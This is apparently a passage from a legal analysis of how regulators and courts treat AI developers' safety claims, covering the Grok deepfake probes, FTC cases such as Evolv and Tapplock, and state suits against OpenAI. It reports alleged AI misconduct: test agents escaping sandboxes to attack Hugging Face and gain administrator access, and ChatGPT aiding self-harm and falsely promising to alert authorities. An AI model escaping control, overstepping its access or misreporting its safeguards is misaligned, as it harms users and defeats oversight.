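Two of the earliest investigations began because of the harm Grok's images caused. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced one on January 14, hours before X published its statement, and called Grok's part in producing the images "shocking", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). California had not sued by November 23, when Stanciuc's *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (2026) described those two states' lawsuits as the first of their kind.

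Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, had also opened its investigation before the statement. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Ofcom (2026) was still giving updates on the case in October. X could lose either case even if everything it said about its safeguards was true.

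New laws against "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people, also depend only on the harm. Minnesota passed the first such state law in May, and xAI challenged it in court in July, according to Fortune (2026). An EU ban took effect in early December.

The European Commission's inquiry covers both the harm and the company's account of it. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a closely related system. If the Commission takes a narrower view of what counts as a related system, the omission may have been lawful. The inquiry had produced no outcome by December 3.

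In January, 35 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to xAI. The North Carolina Department of Justice, which helped to lead the effort, acknowledged that the company's measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualised images. The attorneys general still asked how xAI would ensure that Grok was "no longer capable" of producing such images without consent. No developer of a capable image model can honestly promise that, so regulators who ask for it encourage developers to overclaim.

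Three lawsuits depend directly on what the companies told the public. Baltimore sued in March under its consumer protection ordinance, alleging that xAI had promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people (Stempel, 2026). Virginia and Oregon, which had signed the January letter, sued on November 23 under their consumer protection laws. Virginia calls X's January statements "false, deceptive or misleading" because users could still make the images through the app and website. As reported, that argument relies more on how narrow the statements were than on any false wording, so it may matter a great deal whether the court considers their literal text or the impression they left. Virginia seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation, so 10,000 such violations would cost $25 million.

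Oregon also cites later tests and X's "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation. That phrase is harder to challenge as misleading, because it could describe how X punishes offenders rather than how well Grok blocks them. Oregon also notes that X and xAI sent 220,234 reports of suspected child exploitation to the national tip line in January, up from 116,850 in December. The rise could reflect more abuse, better detection or both.

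Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, accused xAI of having "lied to our faces about non-existent safety measures". If he meant the January measures, he overstated his case, because Reuters found that those measures had some effect.

SpaceXSI denies that it tolerated the abuse. In response to the lawsuits, it said that bad actors had deliberately broken its rules and worked hard to get around its safeguards, and that it had promptly tightened them. It also said that classifiers screen every prompt and output, and that its protections are meant to refuse every request for explicit images of real people or of minors. The company gave no figures for how often the protections succeed. The new wording covers more products than the January statement but less content, because a picture of someone in a bikini can be revealing without necessarily being explicit. Some edits that X said in January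 it had blocked could therefore get through without contradicting SpaceXSI's November statement.

### Why announcing a fix is risky

The claim that Grok is "safe" is vague enough for a company to argue over its meaning, but anyone with an account and a photo can test the claim that Grok no longer performs a particular edit. Testers know which requests to try because the scandal made them public, and any failure after the company makes the claim contradicts it.

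Even a good fix is likely to fail such a test. If it blocks 95% of attempts, a newsroom that makes 50 independent attempts still has about a 92% chance of getting at least one image, which is enough to contradict a company's claim that its measures "prevent" such images. At the January rate of about 270,000 sexualised images a day, a fix that stopped 99% of them would still let through about 2,700 a day.

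A company that announces a fix also admits that it knew about the problem. That makes it harder to pass off a remaining gap as an honest mistake, particularly if the company could have found it by trying the old requests on its own app. Users may also act on the announcement. Someone who had taken down family photos in early January might have put them back after reading that X had solved the problem.

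Precise wording gives the company a better defence where the fix works. X can cite Reuters' finding that the flood of images from Grok's public account had subsided, whereas a company that had only called its chatbot safe would have no comparable result to cite. The defence applies only to the account named in the statement, and only while the block works.

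## The FTC's case against Evolv and the law of deceptive advertising

The states suing over Grok rely on their own consumer protection laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national equivalent, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC's closest precedent for an overclaim about misuse safeguards is its case against Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company that sells walk-through weapons scanners. The FTC sued Evolv in November 2024 and settled the case at the same time. Like a classifier, an Evolv scanner must detect a few dangerous cases among many harmless ones, and some people try to hide the dangerous ones.

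### What Evolv promised and what the scanners did

The Evolv Express scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects that people carry past it. Evolv marketed it as an AI-powered alternative to metal detectors. When the FTC sued, more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners, and school systems made up half of Evolv's business.

The FTC alleged that Evolv advertised its scanners as able to detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings, so nobody would need to empty their pockets. Evolv also claimed that the scanners were faster and more accurate than metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70%. The FTC objected to the term "weapons detection" as well, calling it "solely a marketing distinction" because the scanners detect only metal, according to a passage of the complaint quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a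 digital rights group.

In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that a student brought into a school, and someone used it to stab a student. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that is the share of unarmed people who set off the alarm, a school with 1,000 unarmed students would have to stop 500 of them every morning. Laptops, binders and water bottles set off false alarms.

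Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 to catch more knives, but conceded that it would still miss some, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff. Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors* explains that the FTC accused Evolv of falsely implying that customers could avoid this trade-off. A scanner can detect all weapons by alarming at everything, or ignore all harmless items by never alarming, but Evolv's customers needed one setting that did both. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers involved the same trade-off, as the version that withstood bug-bounty participants also refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

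The complaint's second count was about testing. Evolv had promoted a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the FTC's allegations that Evolv helped to design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at its conferences. An AI developer that chooses its red-teamers' targets, edits their report and then advertises "independent red-teaming" could face the same charge, even if every number in the report is correct.

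Evolv's scanners detected certain pistols only 92% of the time, according to a test report quoted by the consumer group Truth in Advertising. The report recommended "full-transparency to potential customers". The group also found that Evolv first advertised "weapons-free zones" but toned down its slogans over little more than a year.

According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, Evolv said the FTC had challenged only its past descriptions of its products, not their "core efficacy". The order does let Evolv keep selling the scanners. But Ferguson writes that the complaint alleged the scanners "failed to reliably detect guns and knives" at average settings, which seems to challenge their performance as well as Evolv's wording.

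The comparison with jailbreaks is limited. Nothing in the FTC's account suggests that the student did anything clever to hide the knife, so Evolv's scanners failed against an ordinary attempt. A classifier that takes a specialist seven hours to beat has failed in a much less damaging way, and a company that described it accurately would face little legal risk from this precedent.

### The order

A federal magistrate judge signed the settlement on December 5, 2024. Under the order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it paid nothing. Because Evolv settled, no court ruled on whether its claims were deceptive. The case shows other companies what the FTC will pursue, but the order does not bind them.

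The order permanently bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs, test results or its use of AI unless the claims are not misleading and the company already has evidence that they are true. The ban covers implied claims, including those made through a product's name. The evidence must come from tests or studies that qualified people conducted objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as reliable. It must also be sufficient "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence".

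That last condition would matter a great deal for claims about AI safeguards. Under an order like Evolv's, OpenAI could not advertise FAR.AI's clean result for GPT-5.6 Sol and ignore the jailbreaks that AISI found in the same family of models. A company would also struggle to support a claim about resistance to determined attackers with static tests alone, because Nasr and colleagues have shown that such tests reveal little about it.

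Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts, which typically ran for several years. Schools that had signed between April 1, 2022 and June 30, 2023 had 60 days to decide, unless they had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days, bought 15 or more, or added more scanners after 45 days of use. The order doesn't give a reason for these exclusions, but the excluded schools had probably had a better chance to find out how well the scanners worked. Evolv had to email the eligible schools to tell them that, according to the FTC, some of its marketing claims "were misleading".

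### What counts as deception

The FTC still uses the test for deception it set out in a 1983 policy statement. The FTC must show that a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and that it is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

Implied claims and half-truths can be deceptive, and misleading even a small share of consumers can be enough, as the law firm Spencer Fane points out. To show deception, the FTC doesn't have to weigh the harm against a product's benefits, as it would if it called the practice unfair. It also doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, so a developer that sincerely believed its classifier worked could still lose.

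In many cases, the main dispute is over what an advertisement implied. According to *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026), the FTC may rely on its own reading where an implied claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as a survey, of how consumers understood the advertisement. This distinction matters for statements like X's January statement about Grok, which professional reporters read in several different ways within a day.

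The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about central features, such as performance and safety, are material. That presumption may be easier to rebut for chatbot safeguards. Evolv's customers were paying only for protection, whereas somebody who wants help with homework may not care whether the chatbot would help a stranger make a bomb. A chatbot company could argue that its safeguards against weapons misuse never affected the purchase. The argument would be much weaker if the buyer were a school, or if the safeguard protected the buyer's own children.

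Under the substantiation rule, an advertiser must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC can win without proving the claim false, because consumers take a number or a performance promise to mean that the company has evidence for it. A company that says "tests prove" something must have tests that prove it. If it makes no such claim about its evidence, the amount it needs depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would cause, the cost of better evidence and what experts in the field consider adequate. A developer that advertises strong safeguards based on a guess breaks the rule even if the guess turns out to be right.

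### Workado and Tapplock

In 2025 the FTC applied the rule to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance, and that Workado had developed it to classify academic writing. The company was selling it to people who wanted to check many other kinds of text. A test score therefore supports a claim only about the kind of material tested, so a safeguard's score supports a claim only about the kinds of attack used in the test.

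The FTC's 2020 case against Tapplock is closer to a jailbreak because researchers deliberately attacked the product. Tapplock advertised its internet-connected padlocks as secure and designed to be "unbreakable". According to the FTC, one researcher opened a lock within seconds by unscrewing its back panel, and others found flaws in its software. The FTC alleged that Tapplock had no programme for finding such weaknesses before researchers did. The settlement barred Tapplock from misrepresenting its security and required it to set up a security programme that outside assessors would review.

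Tapplock's problem was that it had promised strength it had apparently not checked, and its lock could be opened with only a screwdriver. The FTC didn't demand a lock that nobody could open, since no such lock exists. A developer whose chatbot's safeguards can be bypassed with a jailbreak that has been on the internet for a year is in much the same position.

### Three statements about a chatbot

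Suppose the maker of Tarn, the invented assistant, advertises that it "refuses harmful requests". This is a factual claim about the product, but it doesn't specify how often Tarn refuses or which users it refuses. Readers might take it to mean that Tarn usually refuses people who ask openly, which is probably true, or that it refuses harmful requests however they are worded. The FTC could have trouble proving that those three words alone convey the second meaning, and would probably want a survey. Its task would be easier if the advertisement also showed a parent handing Tarn to a child, or if the headline were "Worry-free AI". In the Evolv case, the FTC treated the company's marketing as a promise to detect all weapons, so a company shouldn't count on it choosing the modest reading.

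The claim "Refuses 99.8% of harmful requests" is easier to attack. It is an express claim about safety, so the FTC would presume that it is material, and it implies that somebody has run a sound test. Suppose the developer sent Tarn 5,000 blunt requests and Tarn answered ten. The figure is accurate for that test. But if 5% of the harmful requests Tarn receives in real use contain a jailbreak, 40% of those succeed, and Tarn answers the rest at the tested rate, it will answer about 2,190 of every 100,000 harmful requests, not the 200 that the advertisement led customers to expect. As with Workado, the developer's test would not have measured what it advertised.

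The developer could excuse a small difference by arguing that no reasonable person expects a test to match real use exactly. But here the failure rate is eleven times as high as advertised, and the developer chose the test requests.

"Cannot be used to build weapons" is the worst of the three. It allows no failures, so a single documented case contradicts it, and no amount of testing could have supported it for a capable model. "Weapons" is also too broad a word. The developer might mean biological weapons, for which its classifiers are strongest, while a customer would also think of guns and home-made explosives. The developer could defend the claim if Tarn were too weak to help with any weapon, but it would need tests showing that and would have to keep checking as it improved the model.

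### What a disclaimer can cure

A disclaimer can limit a claim that would otherwise be too broad. If the 99.8% figure appeared as "99.8% of plainly worded requests in our tests", with a warning in type of the same size that people can get round the safeguards, most readers would no longer take it as a promise about jailbreaks. Sayyed notes that the disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and proportionate to the expectation it corrects.

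Fine print or a warning in the terms of service can't correct a misleading claim that is displayed prominently. This matters for AI developers because they tend to put their most candid statements in system cards, which few customers read. Anthropic's launch post disclosed AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but if an advertisement said only "safe for general use", that disclosure would not make it accurate.

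A disclaimer can't fix a claim that it contradicts, as "determined users may succeed" contradicts "cannot be used to build weapons". If a deceptive advertisement brings customers to the company, the FTC can treat it as unlawful even if a salesperson tells them the truth before they pay. Evolv said that it had always encouraged customers to test the technology for themselves. That was good advice, but encouraging customers to test a product doesn't excuse false claims about it.

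### When puffery is a defence

Sayyed considers slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" and "Meet your thinking partner" to be puffery, meaning claims that reasonable consumers don't take seriously. A company can't defend a claim as puffery when it is specific enough to check.

Safety claims often fall between puffery and factual claims. One marketing line calls Claude "safe, accurate, and secure". *Public Comment re* (Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño, 2026), a submission from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes this and similar lines as aspirational promises that no randomised trial could confirm, and contrasts them with the specific, measurable claims in earlier FTC cases. That is right about a word like "helpful", but testers can and do measure how well a model resists attacks, and the FTC treated "secure" as a factual claim when Tapplock used it about a padlock.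 "Secure" would be harder to dismiss as puffery on a page that sells Claude to banks than in a general description of the company's aims.

### Business customers

Section 5 protects organisations as well as individuals. Evolv's customers included schools, hospitals and stadiums, and none of the five commissioners doubted that the law covered them. The FTC judges a claim from the viewpoint of the people it is aimed at, so whether a claim is deceptive can depend on how much they know about the subject. A bank's security team would probably know that "no universal jailbreak found" doesn't rule out narrow ones, while a head teacher might not.

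A business that builds Tarn into its own product and repeats the 99.8% figure is making the claim too, and needs its own reasonable basis for it. The developer may also be responsible if it supplied the figure for the business to repeat. The order against Evolv forbids the company from "assisting others in making" unsupported claims.

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a business customer that relied on an overstated claim has to sue under contract law, the law of misrepresentation or a state statute. Competitors can sue over false advertising under a separate federal law, the Lanham Act.

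### Limits on money

A company that breaks Section 5 for the first time usually faces no fine. The FTC can ask a court for an injunction under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, and for many years it also used that section to recover customers' money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) doesn't allow the FTC to recover money.

The decision explains the odd remedy in the Evolv case. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the case but argued that the right to cancel amounted to a refund, because it released schools from payments they had agreed to make. Holyoak warned that if canceling a contract counts as an injunction, the FTC could also undo the sale of an extended warranty by a car dealer who had deceived the customer. Ferguson agreed that the FTC was "on the very edge of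 its authority", but thought the order was within that authority because it affected only future payments. A school with two years left on its contract could stop paying for those years, but it couldn't recover what it had already spent.

Both commissioners' arguments had merit, but Evolv had agreed to the order, so no court had to decide between them. An AI developer that refused to settle could raise Holyoak's objection. The remedy would also do little for customers who pay for a chatbot by the month, because they can usually cancel anyway.

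The FTC can also seek refunds under Section 19 of the Act if a company has broken certain FTC rules, or if the FTC first wins an administrative case and then persuades a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC relied partly on Section 19 in its case against Growth Cave, which sold money-making programmes, and the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* includes a payment. An overclaim about a chatbot's safeguards doesn't obviously break any of the rules that Section 19 covers.

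The FTC may have another way to act when a product is sold by online subscription. A 2010 law requires sellers of online subscriptions to disclose all material terms before they charge a customer, and breaking it can lead to refunds and fines. In 2021 the FTC used that law against MoviePass, a cinema subscription service, for hiding limits on the service itself. It might try the same argument against a company that hid a serious weakness in its safeguards, though a court could well decide that a weakness isn't a "term".

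Once a company is under an FTC order, each violation can cost it more than $50,000, and a claim that appears in thousands of advertisements could involve many violations. Evolv must also file compliance notices and create records for ten years, including a copy of each different advertisement. But a developer considering its first overclaim has little to fear financially from the FTC. Investors may cost it more. When the FTC acted, Evolv already faced investor lawsuits and an inquiry by the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to NBC Chicago.

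### The FTC since 2025

The Evolv case followed Operation AI Comply, a set of five actions against deceptive AI claims that the FTC announced in September 2024. In January 2025, shortly before the change of administration, the FTC finalized orders against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", and IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. The FTC continued this work under the new administration, suing Growth Cave in February and finalizing the Workado order in August. Ferguson, who had supported the Evolv complaint in full, is now the FTC's chairman.

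The FTC has become less willing to blame a developer for what customers might do with its product. In December 2025, it set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. That case was about how the tool could be misused, whereas Evolv and Workado had made performance claims that they allegedly couldn't support. The current FTC is therefore less likely to act against a developer that has said nothing about its weak safeguards than against one that has exaggerated how well they work.

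### The July 2026 proposal

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) voted 2-0 to seek comments on a new theory of deception. The comment period closed on July 31. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final version wouldn't bind courts. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, says a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance.

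The FTC's proposal starts from the idea that AI companies have told consumers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answers they can. The FTC argues that a company probably deceives consumers if it secretly trains its system to pursue some other aim. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, lists the FTC's examples, which include advancing an ideology, responding to political pressure and avoiding liability under state laws such as Colorado's. Honest errors caused by the limits of the technology, including hallucinations, generally don't count as deception. A company can protect itself with a prominent disclosure. The FTC also suggests that federal law overrides state laws that require what it considers deception.

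Critics came from several political directions. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objects that the FTC doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. Sayyed, in a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, also questions the FTC's evidence. The FTC cites a figure that consumers accept AI answers without checking them over 90% of the time. That may show that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they think the developer trained the system to do.

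In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that there is no neutral version of a chatbot for the FTC to protect, because developers make choices at every stage of training. They compare the proposal to a rule that newspapers must carry a warning if an agency thinks their politics have distorted the news. They consider this unconstitutional, but they accept that the FTC has power over AI companies' marketing claims and "security representations". So the FTC could still bring a case like Evolv over claims about safeguards, even if the critics defeat the whole proposal.

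### Could it reach undisclosed safeguards?

On its face, the theory covers safeguards. A model might refuse to help a security engineer with an exploit because it has been trained to pursue another aim, preventing misuse. Inserra and colleagues give the example of Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers send some requests to a weaker model. They argue that this would make Anthropic appear to be deceiving users under the proposal.

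The example doesn't work well, because Fable 5 tells users when it makes the switch. The FTC also made an exception for such cases in a footnote that, according to Sayyed, covers limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect. Sayyed finds the exception sensible as policy but sees no basis for it in the law of deception. If secretly pursuing fairness misleads a user who wanted something else, then secretly pursuing safety should too, unless consumers expect only the pursuit of safety.

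Consumers may well expect AI systems to be safe. The FTC itself concedes that these systems pursue several aims at once and that people often expect this. Developers have advertised their safeguards for years, and most regular chatbot users have probably had a request refused. The FTC could have based the exception on a survey of consumers' expectations. The exception also has gaps. It might not cover a refusal to explain a published laboratory method, since the First Amendment often protects such explanations and the subject isn't cybersecurity.

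The proposal adds little to the law on overstated safeguards. A jailbroken model does what the user asked against the developer's wishes, so the developer hasn't steered the answer away from the user's aim. A false promise that jailbreaks don't work would be an ordinary deceptive claim, like those the FTC challenged in its case against Tapplock.

Hidden safeguards are a more serious possibility. Suppose Tarn's developer, worried about biological weapons, trains it to give biologists deliberately vague answers without telling them. If Tarn openly refused, they could look elsewhere, but they may instead mistake a weakened answer for the best Tarn can do. This could be deceptive even under the 1983 test if the developer had advertised expert help with biology. The developer would only have to tell users that Tarn limits some biology answers. It might object that disclosure would help attackers,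 but it wouldn't have to reveal which words trigger the limit.

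## The state lawsuits against OpenAI

Ten US states sued OpenAI in 2026 for misleading the public about safety. Florida sued on June 1, eight more states on October 14, and California on November 16. Florida and the eight states challenge OpenAI's assurances that ChatGPT is safe and suitable for young people, while California's case is about how the company tests unreleased models. The harms the states describe mostly involve a chatbot that failed to refuse, or AI agents that escaped from a test. These cases have therefore not yet directly tested a company's claim that its model refuses dangerous requests.

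### Florida

Florida sues five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in the Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). The state most directly attacks a statement from OpenAI's LinkedIn page, "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Florida also objects to OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission" and alleges that the company falsely presents ChatGPT as adequately tested.

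Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT doesn't check users' ages, and that OpenAI's parental controls work only if a family chooses to link its accounts. The state cites a 2025 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which researchers posed as teenagers. In a typical conversation, ChatGPT gave them a brief warning and then a detailed plan for drug use, a restrictive diet or self-injury.

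Florida also cites the case of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. The state alleges that ChatGPT never refused to take part in those conversations and helped him plan his death. It also alleges that ChatGPT answered questions from the student accused of killing two people at Florida State University that year, including one about his gun minutes before the shooting.

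Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o, the model Raine used, to beat Google by a day. The state also alleges that OpenAI evaluated the model for one week instead of the months it needed, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

The complaint has ten counts. Four fall under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, one each for deception, unfair practices, unconscionable practices and collecting children's data. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (harm to the community as a whole). Florida could therefore lose every argument about what OpenAI's advertisements meant and still win on the design of the product.

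Florida wants civil penalties, damages that could include punitive damages, and a permanent ban on misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks. On September 28 it asked for much more, according to Walker and Lotz (2026) in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. The state wants a temporary order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to Stan (2026) in *Stop calling it safe*. Attorney General James Uthmeier argues that OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology, according to Perry (2026) in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*.

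OpenAI said in response to the June complaint that minors need significant protection and that it had put "industry leading protections and policies" in place, according to News From The States.

### Eight states in October

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own state courts. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. They also object to its general assurances of safety. "OpenAI represented to Arkansans that ChatGPT was safe," said Arkansas attorney general Tim Griffin, who alleges that the company knew of significant risks.

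The states' allegations overlap with Florida's. *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states allege OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents or the authorities. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose known risks. This is a half-truth argument, which doesn't require the states to show that any particular sentence was false.

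All eight states sued under their consumer protection laws and also alleged public nuisance. They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas also wants refunds for users. The state also wants OpenAI to stop testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work. That demand stems from incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests. Those incidents weren't yet public when Florida first sued.

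Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". "Industry-leading" is a new comparative claim that OpenAI would need evidence about competitors' products to support. The remark that no system can be perfect is honest, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI told parents something more reassuring.

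Timing may give OpenAI a better defense. It introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections, in August 2026, and Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may date from before then. That could weaken the case for an injunction, though it wouldn't excuse earlier statements. The states reply that the current version may be no less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, reported in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

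### California and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

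California alleges that OpenAI made misleading assurances that it monitors its models robustly and tests them in secure "sandboxes", which are meant to keep a model from affecting anything outside them. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it didn't follow its internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

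California sued OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and under its public nuisance law. The complaint's heading doesn't cite the state's newer ban on false statements about catastrophic AI risk. The state wants civil penalties and court orders to end the danger.

In October, before California sued, OpenAI said it was reviewing what it called misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident. California alleges that there were similar attacks, including one in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. OpenAI and California may disagree about what counts as similar, and OpenAI's records should help settle this. OpenAI also said at the time that it would keep sharing details of such cases. California alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with little beyond public information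 and redacted messages.

The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and nobody jailbroke a model to carry it out. In August, a group of attorneys general had written to OpenAI about the test. The Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a description of the agents running "without production classifiers", which block dangerous hacking in released products. The attack therefore doesn't show how well those classifiers work. California itself acknowledges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models and complains that it leaves them out during testing.

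The case could still matter to companies that make claims about misuse safeguards. Suppose a developer advertises that it "continuously monitors for misuse", but it monitors only the consumer app and nobody reads the alerts at weekends. California's argument about OpenAI's sandboxes would apply fairly well. The state would compare the developer's public claim with its internal records, and wouldn't need to break the model.

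### Missing refusals and evaded ones

In most of the conversations Florida cites, somebody in distress or planning violence asked ChatGPT for help and it gave it. None of Florida's examples clearly describes a user who got around a refusal, and news reports of the eight states' complaints don't describe one either.

The test with fake teenagers comes closest. ChatGPT's brief warnings suggest that it had been trained to recognise a risk, but a safeguard has failed if ChatGPT gives a warning and then the requested plan, even if the user did nothing to get around the safeguard. Florida also cites a Mother Jones journalist who pretended to plan a mass shooting and got advice about weapons using a free account. Florida doesn't say whether the journalist had to disguise the requests.

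Another alleged false claim about a safeguard came from the chatbot itself. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide in 2025, that it would alert the authorities if he described specific and imminent plans, and that it didn't do so. As with the post from Grok's account promising an urgent fix, the company may not have decided to say this. But it built the system that did, and a user has no way of knowing that the promised safeguard doesn't exist.

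ChatGPT's failures to refuse harmful requests may damage OpenAI more than jailbreaks would. A company can blame a jailbreak on a user who worked hard to break its rules, as SpaceXSI did over Grok, but it's much harder to blame a teenager who simply asked. If ChatGPT answers such plain requests often enough, that also contradicts even a modest claim about refusals, such as "ChatGPT usually declines to help with self-harm".

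### The nonprofits' suit

On November 12, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco. The states' cases are largely about reassurances that OpenAI gave, whereas the nonprofits start from the companies' warnings and argue that they are true.

Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and a warning in Anthropic's share registration documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," the complaint says. It argues that the companies know they can't reliably control their systems and are building more powerful ones anyway.

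If a court accepted that argument, a company could face a lawsuit without having exaggerated its safeguards, and its candour might add to its liability. But these warnings are mainly about future systems escaping human control, so they are weak evidence of how often a current chatbot refuses harmful requests. A chief executive can believe, without contradiction, that AI might cause a catastrophe in ten years and that today's model rarely helps anyone build a weapon.

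### Penalties and who may sue

The laws behind these cases are often called "little FTC Acts". Florida's definition of deception is close to the FTC's, and *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, from the digital privacy group EPIC, stresses that existing consumer law has no exemption for AI. The biggest difference is the money at stake. The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim, and since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision it has had trouble recovering customers' losses. States can often fine a company for a first deceptive claim and recover customers' losses in the same case.

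Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, which under its statute includes cases where the company should have known its conduct was deceptive. Arkansas is asking for the same amount, and for twice as much where the victim was elderly or disabled, according to Stan. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation.

The total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If each of ten misleading posts is one violation, Florida's maximum is $100,000. If each of a million users who saw a post counts separately, the maximum is $10 billion, although a judge could award far less. In California, if each of the 80 losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be only $200,000. The state would have to count differently for the penalties to matter to a company of OpenAI's size. The orders restricting its testing could cost OpenAI far more.

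States have won large sums from technology companies in this way. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to young users of its social media platforms.

State laws also allow more people to sue. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, but Florida's law lets consumers sue for their own losses. California's Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, and only public prosecutors can collect civil penalties. The nonprofits ask only for an injunction. They may have to show that the companies' conduct cost them money, for instance by forcing them to divert staff from other work.

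An attorney general doesn't need such a loss to seek penalties. This could matter if a company overstated its protection against weapons misuse, since its customers might never suffer a measurable loss.

### Likely defences

OpenAI hasn't yet set out a full legal defence in its public replies, but several arguments are likely.

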